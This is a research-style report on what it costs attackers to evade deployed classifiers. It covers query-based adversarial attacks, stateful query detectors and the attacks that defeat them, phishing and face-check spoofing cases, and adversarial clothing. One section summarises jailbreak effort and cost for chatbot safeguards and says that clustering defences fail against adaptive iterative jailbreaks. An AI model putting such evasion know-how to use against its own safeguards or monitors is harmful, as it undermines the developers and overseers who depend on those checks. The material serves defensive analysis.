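Debenedetti and colleagues used the published rules of two social networks to estimate how much worse a flagged query is for an attacker than an unflagged one. Meta allowed up to 1,000 photos in an album, but stopped users from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. X, formerly Twitter, allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers took to mean five to ten. They concluded that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as roughly 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones. The break-even point for HopSkipJump lies inside that range, so it is unclear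 whether the redesign would help an attacker.

They also tried both versions of RayS on 200 images against a commercial filter for nudity and adult content. The original needed 225 queries, of which the filter flagged 172. The redesigned attack needed 311, of which the filter flagged 79. The changes to the images were noticeable but did not hide what the images showed.

The company in this test sells its filter's answers and charges the same for all of them, so nobody lost an account. If an attacker had to open a new $5 account after every seven violations, the original attack would use about 25 accounts ($125) for one image, and the redesigned one about 12 ($60). The saving matters to a spammer with thousands of different images, but neither price would stop someone with a single valuable one. An attacker in no hurry could also wait out Meta's one-day restriction and use fewer accounts.

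### When unflagged queries also cost something

The one-egg method makes sense if unflagged queries are practically free, but *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) points out that large numbers of them are expensive too. It uses X as an example and assumes that the platform suspends an account after ten violations. The redesigned HopSkipJump can send around a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up ten accounts, while sending the unflagged ones in a day would take about 400 accounts at 2,400 posts each.

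The figure of 400 holds only if the attacker opens a new account whenever an old one reaches its daily limit. An attacker who kept ten accounts running could send the same million posts in about six weeks. The unflagged queries would then take more time but fewer accounts, which may suit an attacker whose picture will still be worth posting by then.

Salmani and colleagues designed attacks for any cost ratio. Let c* be the cost of a flagged query when an unflagged one costs 1. Their search splits the remaining range in the proportion 1 to c* and tests the point nearer the safe end. With c* = 1 this is ordinary halving, and as c* grows it approaches the one-egg method. If the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, the expected cost grows no faster than

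c* · log(1/τ) / log(c* + 1)

where τ is the precision the attacker wants, as a fraction of the range. The expected cost of halving grows as c* · log(1/τ), so the advantage of the uneven split increases only with the logarithm of the cost ratio. In a test with c* = 1,000, halving cost about 2.5 times as much.

Many of the queries in these attacks test single points to find a promising direction, and Debenedetti and colleagues had found no good way to reduce how many of those are flagged. Salmani and colleagues moved the test points further into the region the classifier allows and corrected for the shift. They report improvements of up to 40% over earlier attacks, mainly in the form of smaller changes to the image for the same total cost. There was little gain when a flagged query cost only 2 or 5 times as much as an allowed one.

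An attack that needs 40% fewer accounts is more alarming for a classifier's owner than one that makes smaller changes to a picture, because a spammer rarely cares whether a change is almost invisible or just small.

### Would a few hundred flagged queries go unnoticed?

Eykholt and colleagues object that even the redesigned attacks are too easy to detect, since a few hundred bad queries are enough to alert a defender. They compare probing a classifier to guessing a password. A login page locks the account and raises an alert after a few wrong guesses, and they see no reason for a classifier's owner to tolerate more.

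The objection is convincing if the owner connects the alarms. Twelve accounts with seven violations each may look like ordinary rule-breaking if the network handles every account separately, but someone who sees 79 versions of the same picture in one afternoon will suspect an attack. The cost function assigns the same cost to every flagged query, but later queries could cost far more once the owner has recognised the attack and started looking for related accounts.

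### Human time

A count of queries also leaves out the work of designing the attack. Apruzzese and colleagues show this with data from a 2021 contest in which participants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Participants could rewrite a page's code as long as the page looked the same in a browser. Each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing, and a probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. The organisers ranked participants by successful evasions and then by number of queries, and they counted flagged queries the same as others.

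Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors:

| Place | Queries | What is known of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two Kaspersky scientists, finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | No published account |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The winners had planned to copy the detectors' behaviour with a method that takes many queries. When they saw on the public leaderboard that the leader had used only a few hundred, they switched to careful manual changes based on their knowledge of web pages.

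If both winners had worked every day, their solution would have taken 84 person-days, against at most 12 for the person in third place. They probably worked less, since they describe a "wait-and-see" approach. At $300 per day of skilled work, the full difference of 72 days would mean the winners spent an extra $21,600 of labour to save 288 queries, or $75 per query. That made sense in a contest that rewarded low query counts. A criminal who can replace a lost account for $5 would do better to copy the person in third place, or to automate the work and accept thousands of queries.

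### How owners raise the price

An owner can make flagged queries more expensive by banning the accounts that send them, especially if new accounts are hard to get. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) suggest tying each account to a credit card or phone number, or charging a fee for it. They measure a defence by how many accounts an attacker loses before succeeding. If identity checks raised the price of an account from $5 to $50, the redesigned RayS attack on the commercial filter would cost $600 per image instead of $60.

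Rate limits mostly affect unflagged queries. They do little against an attack that needs 311 queries but are a serious obstacle to one that needs a million. Bans and rate limits work well together because an attacker who changes the mix of queries to avoid one runs into the other. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook may also set a lower limit for an account that looks suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block.

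A defender can also give the attacker less information per query. Chen and colleagues propose waiting for a random number of queries after a flagged one before banning the account, so that its user cannot tell which query caused the ban. Delaying answers is also effective when each query depends on the previous answer. If answers came a day late, 328 queries would take almost eleven months.

Some owners get this protection without planning it. The company whose phishing detector Apruzzese and colleagues studied doesn't directly tell attackers whether a page was flagged. To test a page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page, and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist. Eykholt and colleagues note that a malware author may have to infer detection from the malware no longer reporting back; a lost connection would have the same effect.

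Vague feedback also has a drawback for the owner, because legitimate users whose posts disappear without explanation cannot correct an innocent mistake or make a useful complaint. Such feedback is easiest to justify where honest users don't need to see the classifier's output, as with a company's network monitoring.

### Detectors that compare queries

Each query in a typical attack closely resembles the one before, and in 2019 Chen and colleagues introduced a detector that looks for this pattern. It saves a user's recent images in a compressed form that places similar-looking pictures close together. For each new image, it calculates the average distance to the nearest saved ones and raises an alarm if that distance falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

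The detector keeps a separate history for each account, so an attacker can avoid it by spreading queries over many accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that works across accounts. It reduces each image to a short set of fingerprints and compares them with those of earlier queries from all users. When too many match, it rejects the query instead of banning anyone. In early tests, some well-known attacks failed every time. *Blacklight* estimates that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the system cleared its memory once a day and the attacker waited for each reset.

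Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that attackers can use a detector's rejections to learn how similar two queries can be before it reacts, then keep later queries just different enough to avoid rejection. The best versions of this approach raised the attack success rate from close to zero to almost 100% on several sets of images against the four detectors tested, including Blacklight.

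Newer detectors examine whole sequences of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones. An attacker tries many variations of one image, moves to a better one and starts again, which produces a characteristic tree that harmless uploads don't form. Feng and colleagues' attack succeeded 4.08% of the time against this detector, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against another older detector. The new detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless queries.

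Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a check on the classifier's confidence. During an attack the confidence drifts, because the attacker uses each answer to choose the next query. It does not drift this way on successive pictures from a security camera, even though they resemble one another as attack queries do. In tests with five attacks, the detector caught nearly all attack queries and recognised an attack after about 20 queries on one set of images and 45 on the other. It also worked against Feng and colleagues' approach.

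False alarms remain a problem. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on about 132,000 ordinary pictures and voice commands and got no false alarms. Lee and colleagues included camera footage in their tests, and Blacklight with its usual settings wrongly flagged 42% of harmless queries on the harder of their two test sets. They could tune it to produce almost no false alarms, but it then caught only 54% of attack queries. Their own detector averaged a 6% false-alarm rate on that set and zero on the other. The result depends heavily on how often honest users send similar inputs, so an owner should test a detector on the service's own traffic.

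These detectors clearly make simple attacks harder, but it is less certain that the latest ones will stop an attacker who knows how they work. Blacklight also looked almost unbeatable until researchers designed an attack specifically for detectors of its kind, and the newer systems have mostly faced attacks designed for their predecessors. Even an imperfect detector can give the owner time to respond, though. Eykholt and colleagues found that an attacker could get past Blacklight by mixing in enough harmless queries, but this meant sending many more queries and guessing how far back the detector's memory went, and guessing too low would set off the alarm.

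### When the attacker doesn't need to ask

All of these measures depend on the attacker querying the owner's system, so they do nothing against experiments on a copy. Eykholt and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found source code and login credentials belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, on a badly configured public server. A criminal who found them could have downloaded the company's models and tested inputs in private as often as necessary.

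Attackers can also build a surrogate model. The email security company Proofpoint used to include its model's scores in the headers of the messages it scanned. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent it large numbers of emails, collected the scores, and used them to train a surrogate. The messages they then developed to evade the surrogate also evaded the original.

Collecting the training data is not necessarily cheap. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a surrogate has to learn from both bad and good examples, so the attacker must make some flagged queries. A detector designed to stop this kind of copying can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one model, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). At $5 each, that comes to $325. The attacker pays this once, unlike the cost of probing,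 and can use the copy for any number of images until the owner changes the model.

An input that evades a copy of the classifier may still fail against the real one. If each such input has a 20% chance of working and the attacker has many different ones to try, the attacker can expect four flagged queries before the first success, compared with 79 in the commercial filter test. The owner would see only a few unrelated violations, and a detector that looks for similar queries would miss them. Chen and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend combining their detector with a model that resists such transferred inputs.

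Sometimes the attacker controls the device that runs the check. In 2018, two fraudsters in China used manipulated photographs to pass the face check in an app connected to the tax system. They bypassed the phone's camera and fed the images straight to the app, which apparently allowed unlimited attempts without penalty.

### Classifiers that guard chatbots

Developers of AI chatbots also use classifiers, for example to block requests for help with weapons or hacking. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Published estimates of the cost of a jailbreak usually cover the safeguards as a whole, including the chatbot's own training to refuse, so they do not give a separate cost for getting past the classifier.

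The effort required has risen quickly for some models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes what seems to be the same difference as an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies, who leads the institute's team of test attackers, also reported that the team eventually jailbroke every system it tested. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

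Costs vary even more between developers. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that these estimates differed by more than a factor of 100. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no jailbreak that worked across many requests for less than an estimated $14,000.

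A criminal's costs could be higher or lower than these. A criminal has to allow for a ban or prosecution, which official testers who report their findings to the developer have little reason to fear. But a criminal may need only one answer, which can be easier to get than a method that works reliably.

Chatbot developers can also look for groups of similar queries, but they face much the same difficulties as with images. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) tested such a defence and found that attackers who adapted to it succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases. Even when nobody was attacking, the defence blocked 3.5% of harmless traffic, ten times as much as a classifier that judged each query separately.

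## What do profit-seeking attackers do against deployed classifiers?

People who make money from a classifier's mistakes rarely explain their methods, but some have to work in public. A phisher must publish the page meant to get past the detector, and someone selling fake accounts must advertise them. Court cases and company logs also provide some prices and success rates.

### What phishers change

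Apruzzese and colleagues searched the logs of a security company whose phishing detector analyses screenshots of web pages. The detector uses several image classifiers for separate tasks, such as recognising a logo or finding a login form, and scores how likely each page is to be phishing. It automatically blocks or allows pages with a clear score and sends uncertain pages, with scores in between, to human analysts.

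The search covered the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022, and the detector gave uncertain scores to 9,174 pages from that month. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for any that someone might have designed to confuse the detector. They stopped once they had found 100, which took 4,600 screenshots, so only about one in 46 of the pages they checked looked like deliberate evasion. The pages they discarded simply looked unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo or, like Netflix, kept changing its background.

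| Trick | Pages (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tricks. Most of the tricks interfere with software that reads text in images, and phishers have used such methods for decades. One page asked for a "Passwrd", which a person understands but a search for "password" misses. Attackers can use all of these tricks without having a copy of the detector or querying it.

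Apruzzese and colleagues caution that they cannot exclude gradient-based methods, because it is extremely difficult to tell from the picture whether a blurred logo came from a guess or an optimisation. They think guessing is more likely because a phisher with an easy trick that works has little reason to use a harder one. Their sample also favours tricks that only partly worked. Pages that fooled the detector completely, including those from a good gradient attack, would get low phishing scores and never reach an analyst.

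Simple methods have also done well in contests, where attackers had good reason to try clever ones. In a 2020 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, participants received 50 malicious programs and had to get them past several machine learning detectors while keeping the programs working. The winners hid each program inside another one, and all 50 got past every detector. One of those detectors had won the defensive half of the contest. It included a layer to defend against attackers who probe it with queries, and it stopped 77% of the malware that participants submitted. The winners of the 2021 phishing contest used a simple approach too, relying on their knowledge of web pages.

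### Why spammers need volume

A spam post earns very little, since most people who see an advertisement for fake Ray-Bans don't buy any. Suppose that 500 people see each post, one viewer in 50,000 buys, and a sale earns the spammer $10. A post then earns 10 cents on average, so the spammer must write 1,000 posts a day to earn $100. At one post per minute, that would take almost 17 hours.

This need for volume exposes spammers to the first three of Facebook's four layers of checks. The automation layer checks for the scripts that would save spammers time, and it also stops attackers who try to study the system by sending many queries in a short period. The access layer checks for fake and hijacked accounts, which most spammers use. In the activity layer, someone who posts 1,000 advertisements a day stands out, whatever the advertisements show. If these layers work well, most violations that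 reach the fourth, the application layer, are small in scale and come from real users.

Earlier layers should block much professional spam for reasons unrelated to the picture, so the content classifiers in the last layer deal mainly with ordinary people who break a rule.

A spammer could instead post rarely and imitate a normal user. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that such a spammer is harder to detect, but consider it acceptable for the activity layer to miss them, because few spammers will put in that much effort when each post still earns only a few cents. This reasoning does not apply to a scam in which one reply can bring in someone's savings, and it would weaken if AI agents could imitate ordinary users cheaply.

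### The price of variety

Malware authors face a similar problem with volume, because every copy they send out gives antivirus companies another chance to learn what the malware looks like. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a 2022 exchange between Sophos and an academic researcher in which this was the central point.

Joshua Saxe, then chief scientist at Sophos AI, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples were not his team's first priority. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher in the field, largely agreed but argued that an automated search through combinations of changes to a program file could still reveal blind spots in complex systems. Konstantin Berlin called the search the cheap part. He bet that if someone used most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours, and the attacker would have to rewrite the tool that generated the files.

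Suppose, using invented prices, that the tool costs $20,000 to build, each file takes another $1 of computing to optimise, and 500 files get through before the antivirus company recognises the pattern. Each success then costs $41. Research that made optimisation ten times cheaper would help this attacker very little, lowering the cost per success only to $40.10, whereas a tool whose files varied enough to get 1,000 through would lower it to $21.

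Biggio answered that it depends. He said some of the changes, such as adding sections to a file, are legitimate, and the research was never meant to defeat a complete antivirus product. Berlin, too, was only betting. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides had different attackers in mind. Berlin was describing someone who attacks at scale, while many research papers assume a subtle attacker. Someone who needs to get one file onto one valuable computer doesn't need variety and can accept losing the tool afterwards.

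### Passing face checks from home

Many apps verify a new user's identity through the phone's camera. The user blinks or turns their head when asked, and the app checks whether the camera shows a live person who matches a photograph on file. Someone who fails at home can often try again, unlike someone standing in front of a border guard.

A gang in Jiaozhou, a city in eastern China, sold more than 80,000 verified accounts on social and video platforms, according to a police account published by the state news agency Xinhua (新华社) in *揭秘“AI换脸”诈骗黑色产业链* (2026). The gang bought stolen profiles, each with a name, an identity number and a photograph, for 5 to 10 yuan each ($0.70 to $1.40 at 7 yuan to the dollar). It used AI tools to turn the photographs into videos of moving faces, and other software to feed these videos to the platforms' apps in place of the camera's picture. The police seized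 more than 50,000 videos.

In November 2026 the local broadcaster Qingdao TV (青岛广电) reported in *你的照片，可能已被AI做成刷脸视频贩卖* that a court had sentenced eight people to between eight months and five years in prison. One of the two defendants it interviewed said that 50% to 60% of attempts passed, that a video took about ten minutes to make, and that nobody could make more than 30 or 40 a day. The accounts sold for 20 to 50 yuan each.

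If a failed check wastes the profile, then at 10 yuan per profile and a 50% pass rate, the gang used up about 20 yuan's worth of profiles per account, as much as the cheapest accounts sold for. At 5 yuan and 60%, it used up about 8.3 yuan's worth. The true cost may have been lower, because the gang sold more accounts than the number of videos the police found and so probably reused some faces.

The police put the gang's illegal gains at more than 600,000 yuan (about $86,000), or roughly 7.5 yuan per account. That is far below the selling prices, so either costs took most of the revenue or many accounts sold for less. Making 50,000 videos at 40 a day takes 1,250 working days, so a day of this work brought in about 480 yuan ($70) at best. According to the police, most of the suspects were unemployed and in their twenties, so they may not have had a better alternative.

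The gang's margins were so thin that the platforms could have hurt its business without stopping every fake. At a pass rate of 25%, each account would have used up 20 to 40 yuan's worth of profiles, and the cheapest accounts would have earned nothing or lost money. The gang might then have raised its prices, but that would have raised costs for its customers, who used the accounts to advertise foreign gambling and pornography sites because verified accounts can post more freely than unverified ones.

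For a spammer who buys these accounts, a ban costs about $3 to $7. If a platform bans users after ten violations, each flagged query costs 30 to 70 cents.

The gang seems to have lost only time and profiles when checks failed. At the pass rate the defendant gave, 80,000 accounts would mean more than 50,000 failures. Yet the case began in July 2025 when police on a routine online patrol noticed a man openly selling personal data. They then followed the money and data to the others.

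The prison sentences were a much greater loss. An equal split of the 600,000 yuan among the eight people convicted would give each 75,000 yuan, which few people would accept for years in prison. The gang presumably thought arrest was unlikely, as its servers were abroad and it mostly traded in virtual currency. The court convicted the eight of violating citizens' personal information. For sensitive data of this kind, the offence counts as serious from 500 records and as especially serious from 5,000. Once the business was large, the gang had less reason to hold back, because another 10,000 profiles did not move the offence into a higher category.

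### The tax-invoice fraud and its $77 million

The Jiaozhou gang's method was several years old. The two fraudsters who began passing a Chinese tax app's face check in 2018 also used a prepared video. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists their case as a real incident. AVID (2023), another database of AI failures, describes it in the same words and puts the amount they fraudulently collected at $77 million.

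The prosecutors' figures do not support this. The reporter Lan Tianming (兰天鸣, 2021) wrote in *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业* that the defendants had issued false invoices totaling more than 500 million yuan, including tax. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* also gives this as the value of the invoices, converted to $76.2 million. Forgers do not earn the full face value of a false invoice, so an owner who took $77 million as the attack value would greatly overestimate what the fraudsters gained.

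Getting past the face check was a cheap step in this fraud. According to Lan, the gang's specialist bought each portrait with identity data for 30 yuan and charged between 25 and 300 yuan to get past a check. The gang also opened new accounts to collect the discounts that apps offer to new users. An online seller offered Lan a modified phone for 1,650 yuan that would skip the face check in any app. If used for 1,000 accounts, the phone would add less than 2 yuan to the cost of each. A security company told Lan that some workers paid hackers 30 yuan a month to clock in for them on their employers' face-recognition apps.

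Yuan Wei (袁玮, 2021) reported in the *Xinmin Evening News* that the people who defeated the face checks were held criminally liable for the same personal-data offence as the Jiaozhou gang. Prices vary a lot, so the lower price of profiles in Jiaozhou doesn't necessarily mean that the attack has become cheaper. BTW Media describes another Chinese case in which buyers paid 50 to 100 yuan per photo.

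Lan's article also covers an adversarial attack that worked on real devices. Researchers at the company RealAI used an algorithm to design glasses from a single photograph of another person. Wearing them, the researchers unlocked 19 models of smartphone within 15 minutes and got into more than ten financial and government apps. However, a RealAI product manager said that criminals mainly attacked the test for a live person, though adversarial attacks were a growing threat. Designing glasses to impersonate one person at a time is impractical for a business that needs thousands of faces, especially when a video also works.

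### When the account holds money

Criminals also use fake face videos against payment apps and banks, where one success can be worth far more than a social media account. The AI Incident Database includes a report on Fu, a man from Jiangsu province who obtained 1.95 million personal records but used face-swapping software to get into the payment accounts of only 23 people. He changed the passwords and phone numbers of five, then bought two phones through one account for 15,996 yuan (about $2,300). He was sentenced to four and a half years.

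Other attackers did better, at least for a time. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) describes a student in Changsha who bought face-forgery tools online and worked with fraud and money-laundering groups. The thefts came to more than 50,000 yuan before the student went to prison. The OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam* (2026) describes a group in Vietnam that got into more than 1,000 bank accounts and traded them. The OECD uses AI to write these summaries, so they are weaker evidence than the police and court accounts from Jiaozhou.

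A student who can buy the tools does not need to understand them. This reduces the effort required of newcomers but not their risk of arrest, which is probably higher for theft from a bank account because the victim notices the missing money.

### Accounts by the thousand

Companies can treat bans as a running expense too. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. To keep going, the account holders had to avoid being detected as fraudulent, much as a spammer has to get past Facebook's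 access layer.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If each account had cost $5 and Anthropic had eventually banned them all, replacing them would have cost $120,000, or three quarters of a cent per exchange. Banning accounts twice as fast would have doubled that to 1.5 cents. If Anthropic had raised the cost of each new account to $150, for example by requiring proof of a real business, the total would have been $3.6 million.

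AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* cites Anthropic's figures of more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. It also mentions commercial proxy services with "hydra cluster" architectures. The name, which refers to the mythical monster that regrew its heads, suggests that new accounts replaced banned ones.

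None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the accusation. The figures come from a competitor of the accused, so they deserve more caution than figures from a criminal trial. Anthropic's complaint is about how the companies allegedly got access. It calls distillation itself a widely used and legitimate training method, and developers routinely use it on their own models.

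The Jiaozhou gang and whoever ran the Claude accounts had little in common except that both could replace what they lost to a refusal or a ban, and both needed to operate at a large scale. That scale is probably what allowed Anthropic to connect the accounts. A company has more to lose than a spammer when its accounts are connected, since it can be named in public and may lose customers or face sanctions.

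### Attacks that nobody recorded

All of these cases are known because something exposed the attackers. In Jiaozhou it was an open advertisement for personal data, and in Shanghai it was an investigation into false invoices. An attacker who gets past a classifier without causing visible damage leaves no flagged input, and an owner who discovers the attack may choose not to disclose it.

In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts could mean either that such attacks are rare or that victims don't notice or report them.

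Unrecorded attacks probably differ from recorded ones. High-volume attackers are easier to find than someone who evades a classifier twice a year for a large reward, because they make more mistakes and need more customers. The record therefore probably overstates how much of the problem consists of cheap, repetitive attacks. The economic argument for expecting many such attacks doesn't depend on the record, but it applies only to attackers who earn little per success.

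An owner can estimate the rate of undetected attacks by having people review a random sample of the inputs the classifier allowed. If they check 3,000 and find no evasion, the true rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the reviewers can recognise evasion, which is doubtful for a good fake face. On a service that allows a million uploads a day, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 1,000 successful attacks a day.

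## Who tries to evade recognition systems when failure means arrest or destruction?

The gang in Jiaozhou could try another video a minute after failing a face check. When an attempt fails, someone who has handed a doctored passport to a border guard can be arrested at the counter, and a parked bomber can be destroyed by the incoming missile. Some people and armies still try to fool recognition systems under these conditions. Whether that makes sense depends on the marginal failure cost, which is how much more they lose by trying a trick that fails than they would have lost without it.

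### Patches, glasses and clothing

Software that looks for people in camera images usually contains a detector, which draws a box around each possible person and gives it a score. The system ignores boxes with low scores. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that lowers the score. Researchers compute the pattern on a copy of the detector, print it, and film someone wearing it.

*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) used videos of people walking, which is harder than using still photographs because the shirt creases and the wearer's distance from the camera changes. With new wearers in new places, the shirt worked 59% of the time against YOLOv2 and 48% of the time against Faster R-CNN, two common detectors. Success rates were around 10% lower than in digital tests.

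Newer designs cover more of the body and succeed much more often. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its clothes succeeded 96% of the time against Faster R-CNN and more than 64% of the time against each of nine versions of the detector with added defences. Those defences targeted small patches, and enlarging the patch could defeat them. The camouflage suit in *AdvTiles* (2026) succeeded over 90% of the time from most directions, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

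Adversarial textures are not always less effective outdoors. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), the attack's success rate fell from 76% indoors to 64% outdoors against one detector but rose from 91% to 95% against another. However, a separate test of distance stopped at seven metres, and many street cameras are further away than that.

Patches lose more of their effect when they change position or face a different model. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that its own patches, and an older design, failed in most of the positions where the wearer had moved or turned the patch. Someone walking down a street also rarely knows which detector a camera uses. The same paper tested its printed patches on detectors they were not designed for, and the results were too poor to report. Raff, Benaroch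 and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite earlier work in which attacks that always succeeded with full knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time with imperfect knowledge.

Attacks using glasses have a similar history. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face recognition system mistake one wearer for the actress Milla Jovovich in most pictures. They had full knowledge of the system and took the pictures in a room without windows. The RealAI glasses that unlocked 19 models of phone are closer to real use, but a thief can try them on a stolen phone in private, where failure carries little risk of arrest.

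Even a 90% success rate can mean frequent failure, because most of these studies measure success per video frame, and a camera records many frames as someone walks past. If the detector had ten independent chances during one walk and a single detection were enough to raise an alarm, the wearer would get through 35% of the time. With 50 chances, it would be 0.5%. The wearer's real odds are probably better because neighbouring frames look alike, and they would improve further if the system waited for several detections before raising an alarm. Success rates per walk would be much more useful to both attackers and defenders.

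Raff and colleagues discuss a published attack in which a printed sticker on a hat interferes with face recognition. They point out that an obvious sticker, like ostentatious clothing, shows people nearby that the wearer is trying to hide, and may draw more scrutiny than a bare face would. The hat could give a guard a reason to stop a person on a watch list who would otherwise have been one face in a crowd, and none of the success rates include this added risk. A cap and an ordinary medical mask can hide much of a face without looking strange.

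### Project noRecognition

In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security professional, presented patterns from his noRecognition project that are meant to work against many models at once. According to Fast Company Middle East, he ran 31.7 million digital tests to find patterns that confused 11 vision models, using AI to help generate and test them. A crowdfunded clothing line uses the results.

The first public test took place at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, a company known for its licence plate readers. TechSpot quotes Swearingen as saying they had proved it effective. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, called the results promising but saw "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

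There are good reasons to expect such a gap. Anyone who tries millions of patterns and keeps the best will keep some that did well in the test by luck, so the chosen patterns should do worse on new pictures, and worse again on a twelfth model. Printing, lighting and folds should reduce their success further. One drive past one camera shows that the pattern can work, but not how often.

If the police store the camera's video, they can also run a better detector on it next year or have a person watch it. A patterned coat therefore has to work against future models too, and its wearer may not find out for a long time that it failed.

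Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that products of this kind are mostly "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. He sees no reason to trust them without serious testing. His post also quotes a defence of the clothes as a visible sign of resistance, even if they don't work perfectly. That is a fair argument for a lawful protester who wears them partly to be noticed, but it doesn't help a fugitive, who needs them to prevent recognition.

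### How a morphed passport photo works

A morph is a single portrait that blends the faces of two people. If it looks enough like both and a passport office accepts it, the office issues a genuine passport that either can use. One of them, the accomplice, applies for the passport, and the other travels on it.

Face morphing works best for people of the same sex and of similar age and appearance. It depends on passport offices that let applicants supply their own photographs, on paper or as a file. Ngan and Grother (2025), of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face recognition, note in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that people can make morphs with free or cheap software and little skill.

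The traveller's main advantage over wearing a mask is that the manipulation is finished before the journey begins. The traveller shows the camera a real, living face, so a check for masks or screens finds nothing. The passport's security features are also real. Only the portrait is false, because it blends the traveller's face with another person's.

The best-documented cases come from Slovenia. *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2023) cites a September 2021 police report of more than 40 morphing cases in 12 months at Ljubljana airport. The customers were Albanian citizens, and the sellers offered a professional service with a route to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* describes the passport and the itinerary as a package. It also says that people in Mali buy passports with morphed photos to reach Europe, and that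 European border inspectors have found over 1,000 cases.

That total is hard to reconcile with a survey of 20 agencies in 19 countries, which Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reported in 2024. About half of the agencies had never found a morph, and the rest had found between one and five. Even if each of the rest had found five, they would have found around 50 altogether, barely more than the Slovenian police found in a year. The survey may have missed the busiest agencies, or the agencies may count differently. People rather than software had found most of the morphs in the survey. Ngan and Grother say the true prevalence is unknown.

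Some people who try to get a morphed photograph into a passport don't intend to travel on it. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! got a photomontage into a passport so that it could tell the press. Australian immigration officials also suspect morphs in some remote visa applications. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Prince attributes these mostly to travel agents who break the rules on live photographs.

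### How often border checks catch a morph

People are poor at spotting manipulated face photographs. Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025) concludes from earlier research that even trained experts rarely detect more than 60% of them. In experiments reported in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of morphs that blended two faces equally as pictures of the fraudster. Warning them about morphs improved their performance by only 10%, and people whose job involves checking faces did no better. The article suggests choosing border officers with a natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces.

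Ordinary face recognition does not solve the problem either, because it is designed to accept the same person despite age, glasses and bad light, and a morph resembles both people closely enough to pass. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, leading systems have become much better over seven years at recognising people, but their vulnerability to morphs has fallen little, if at all.

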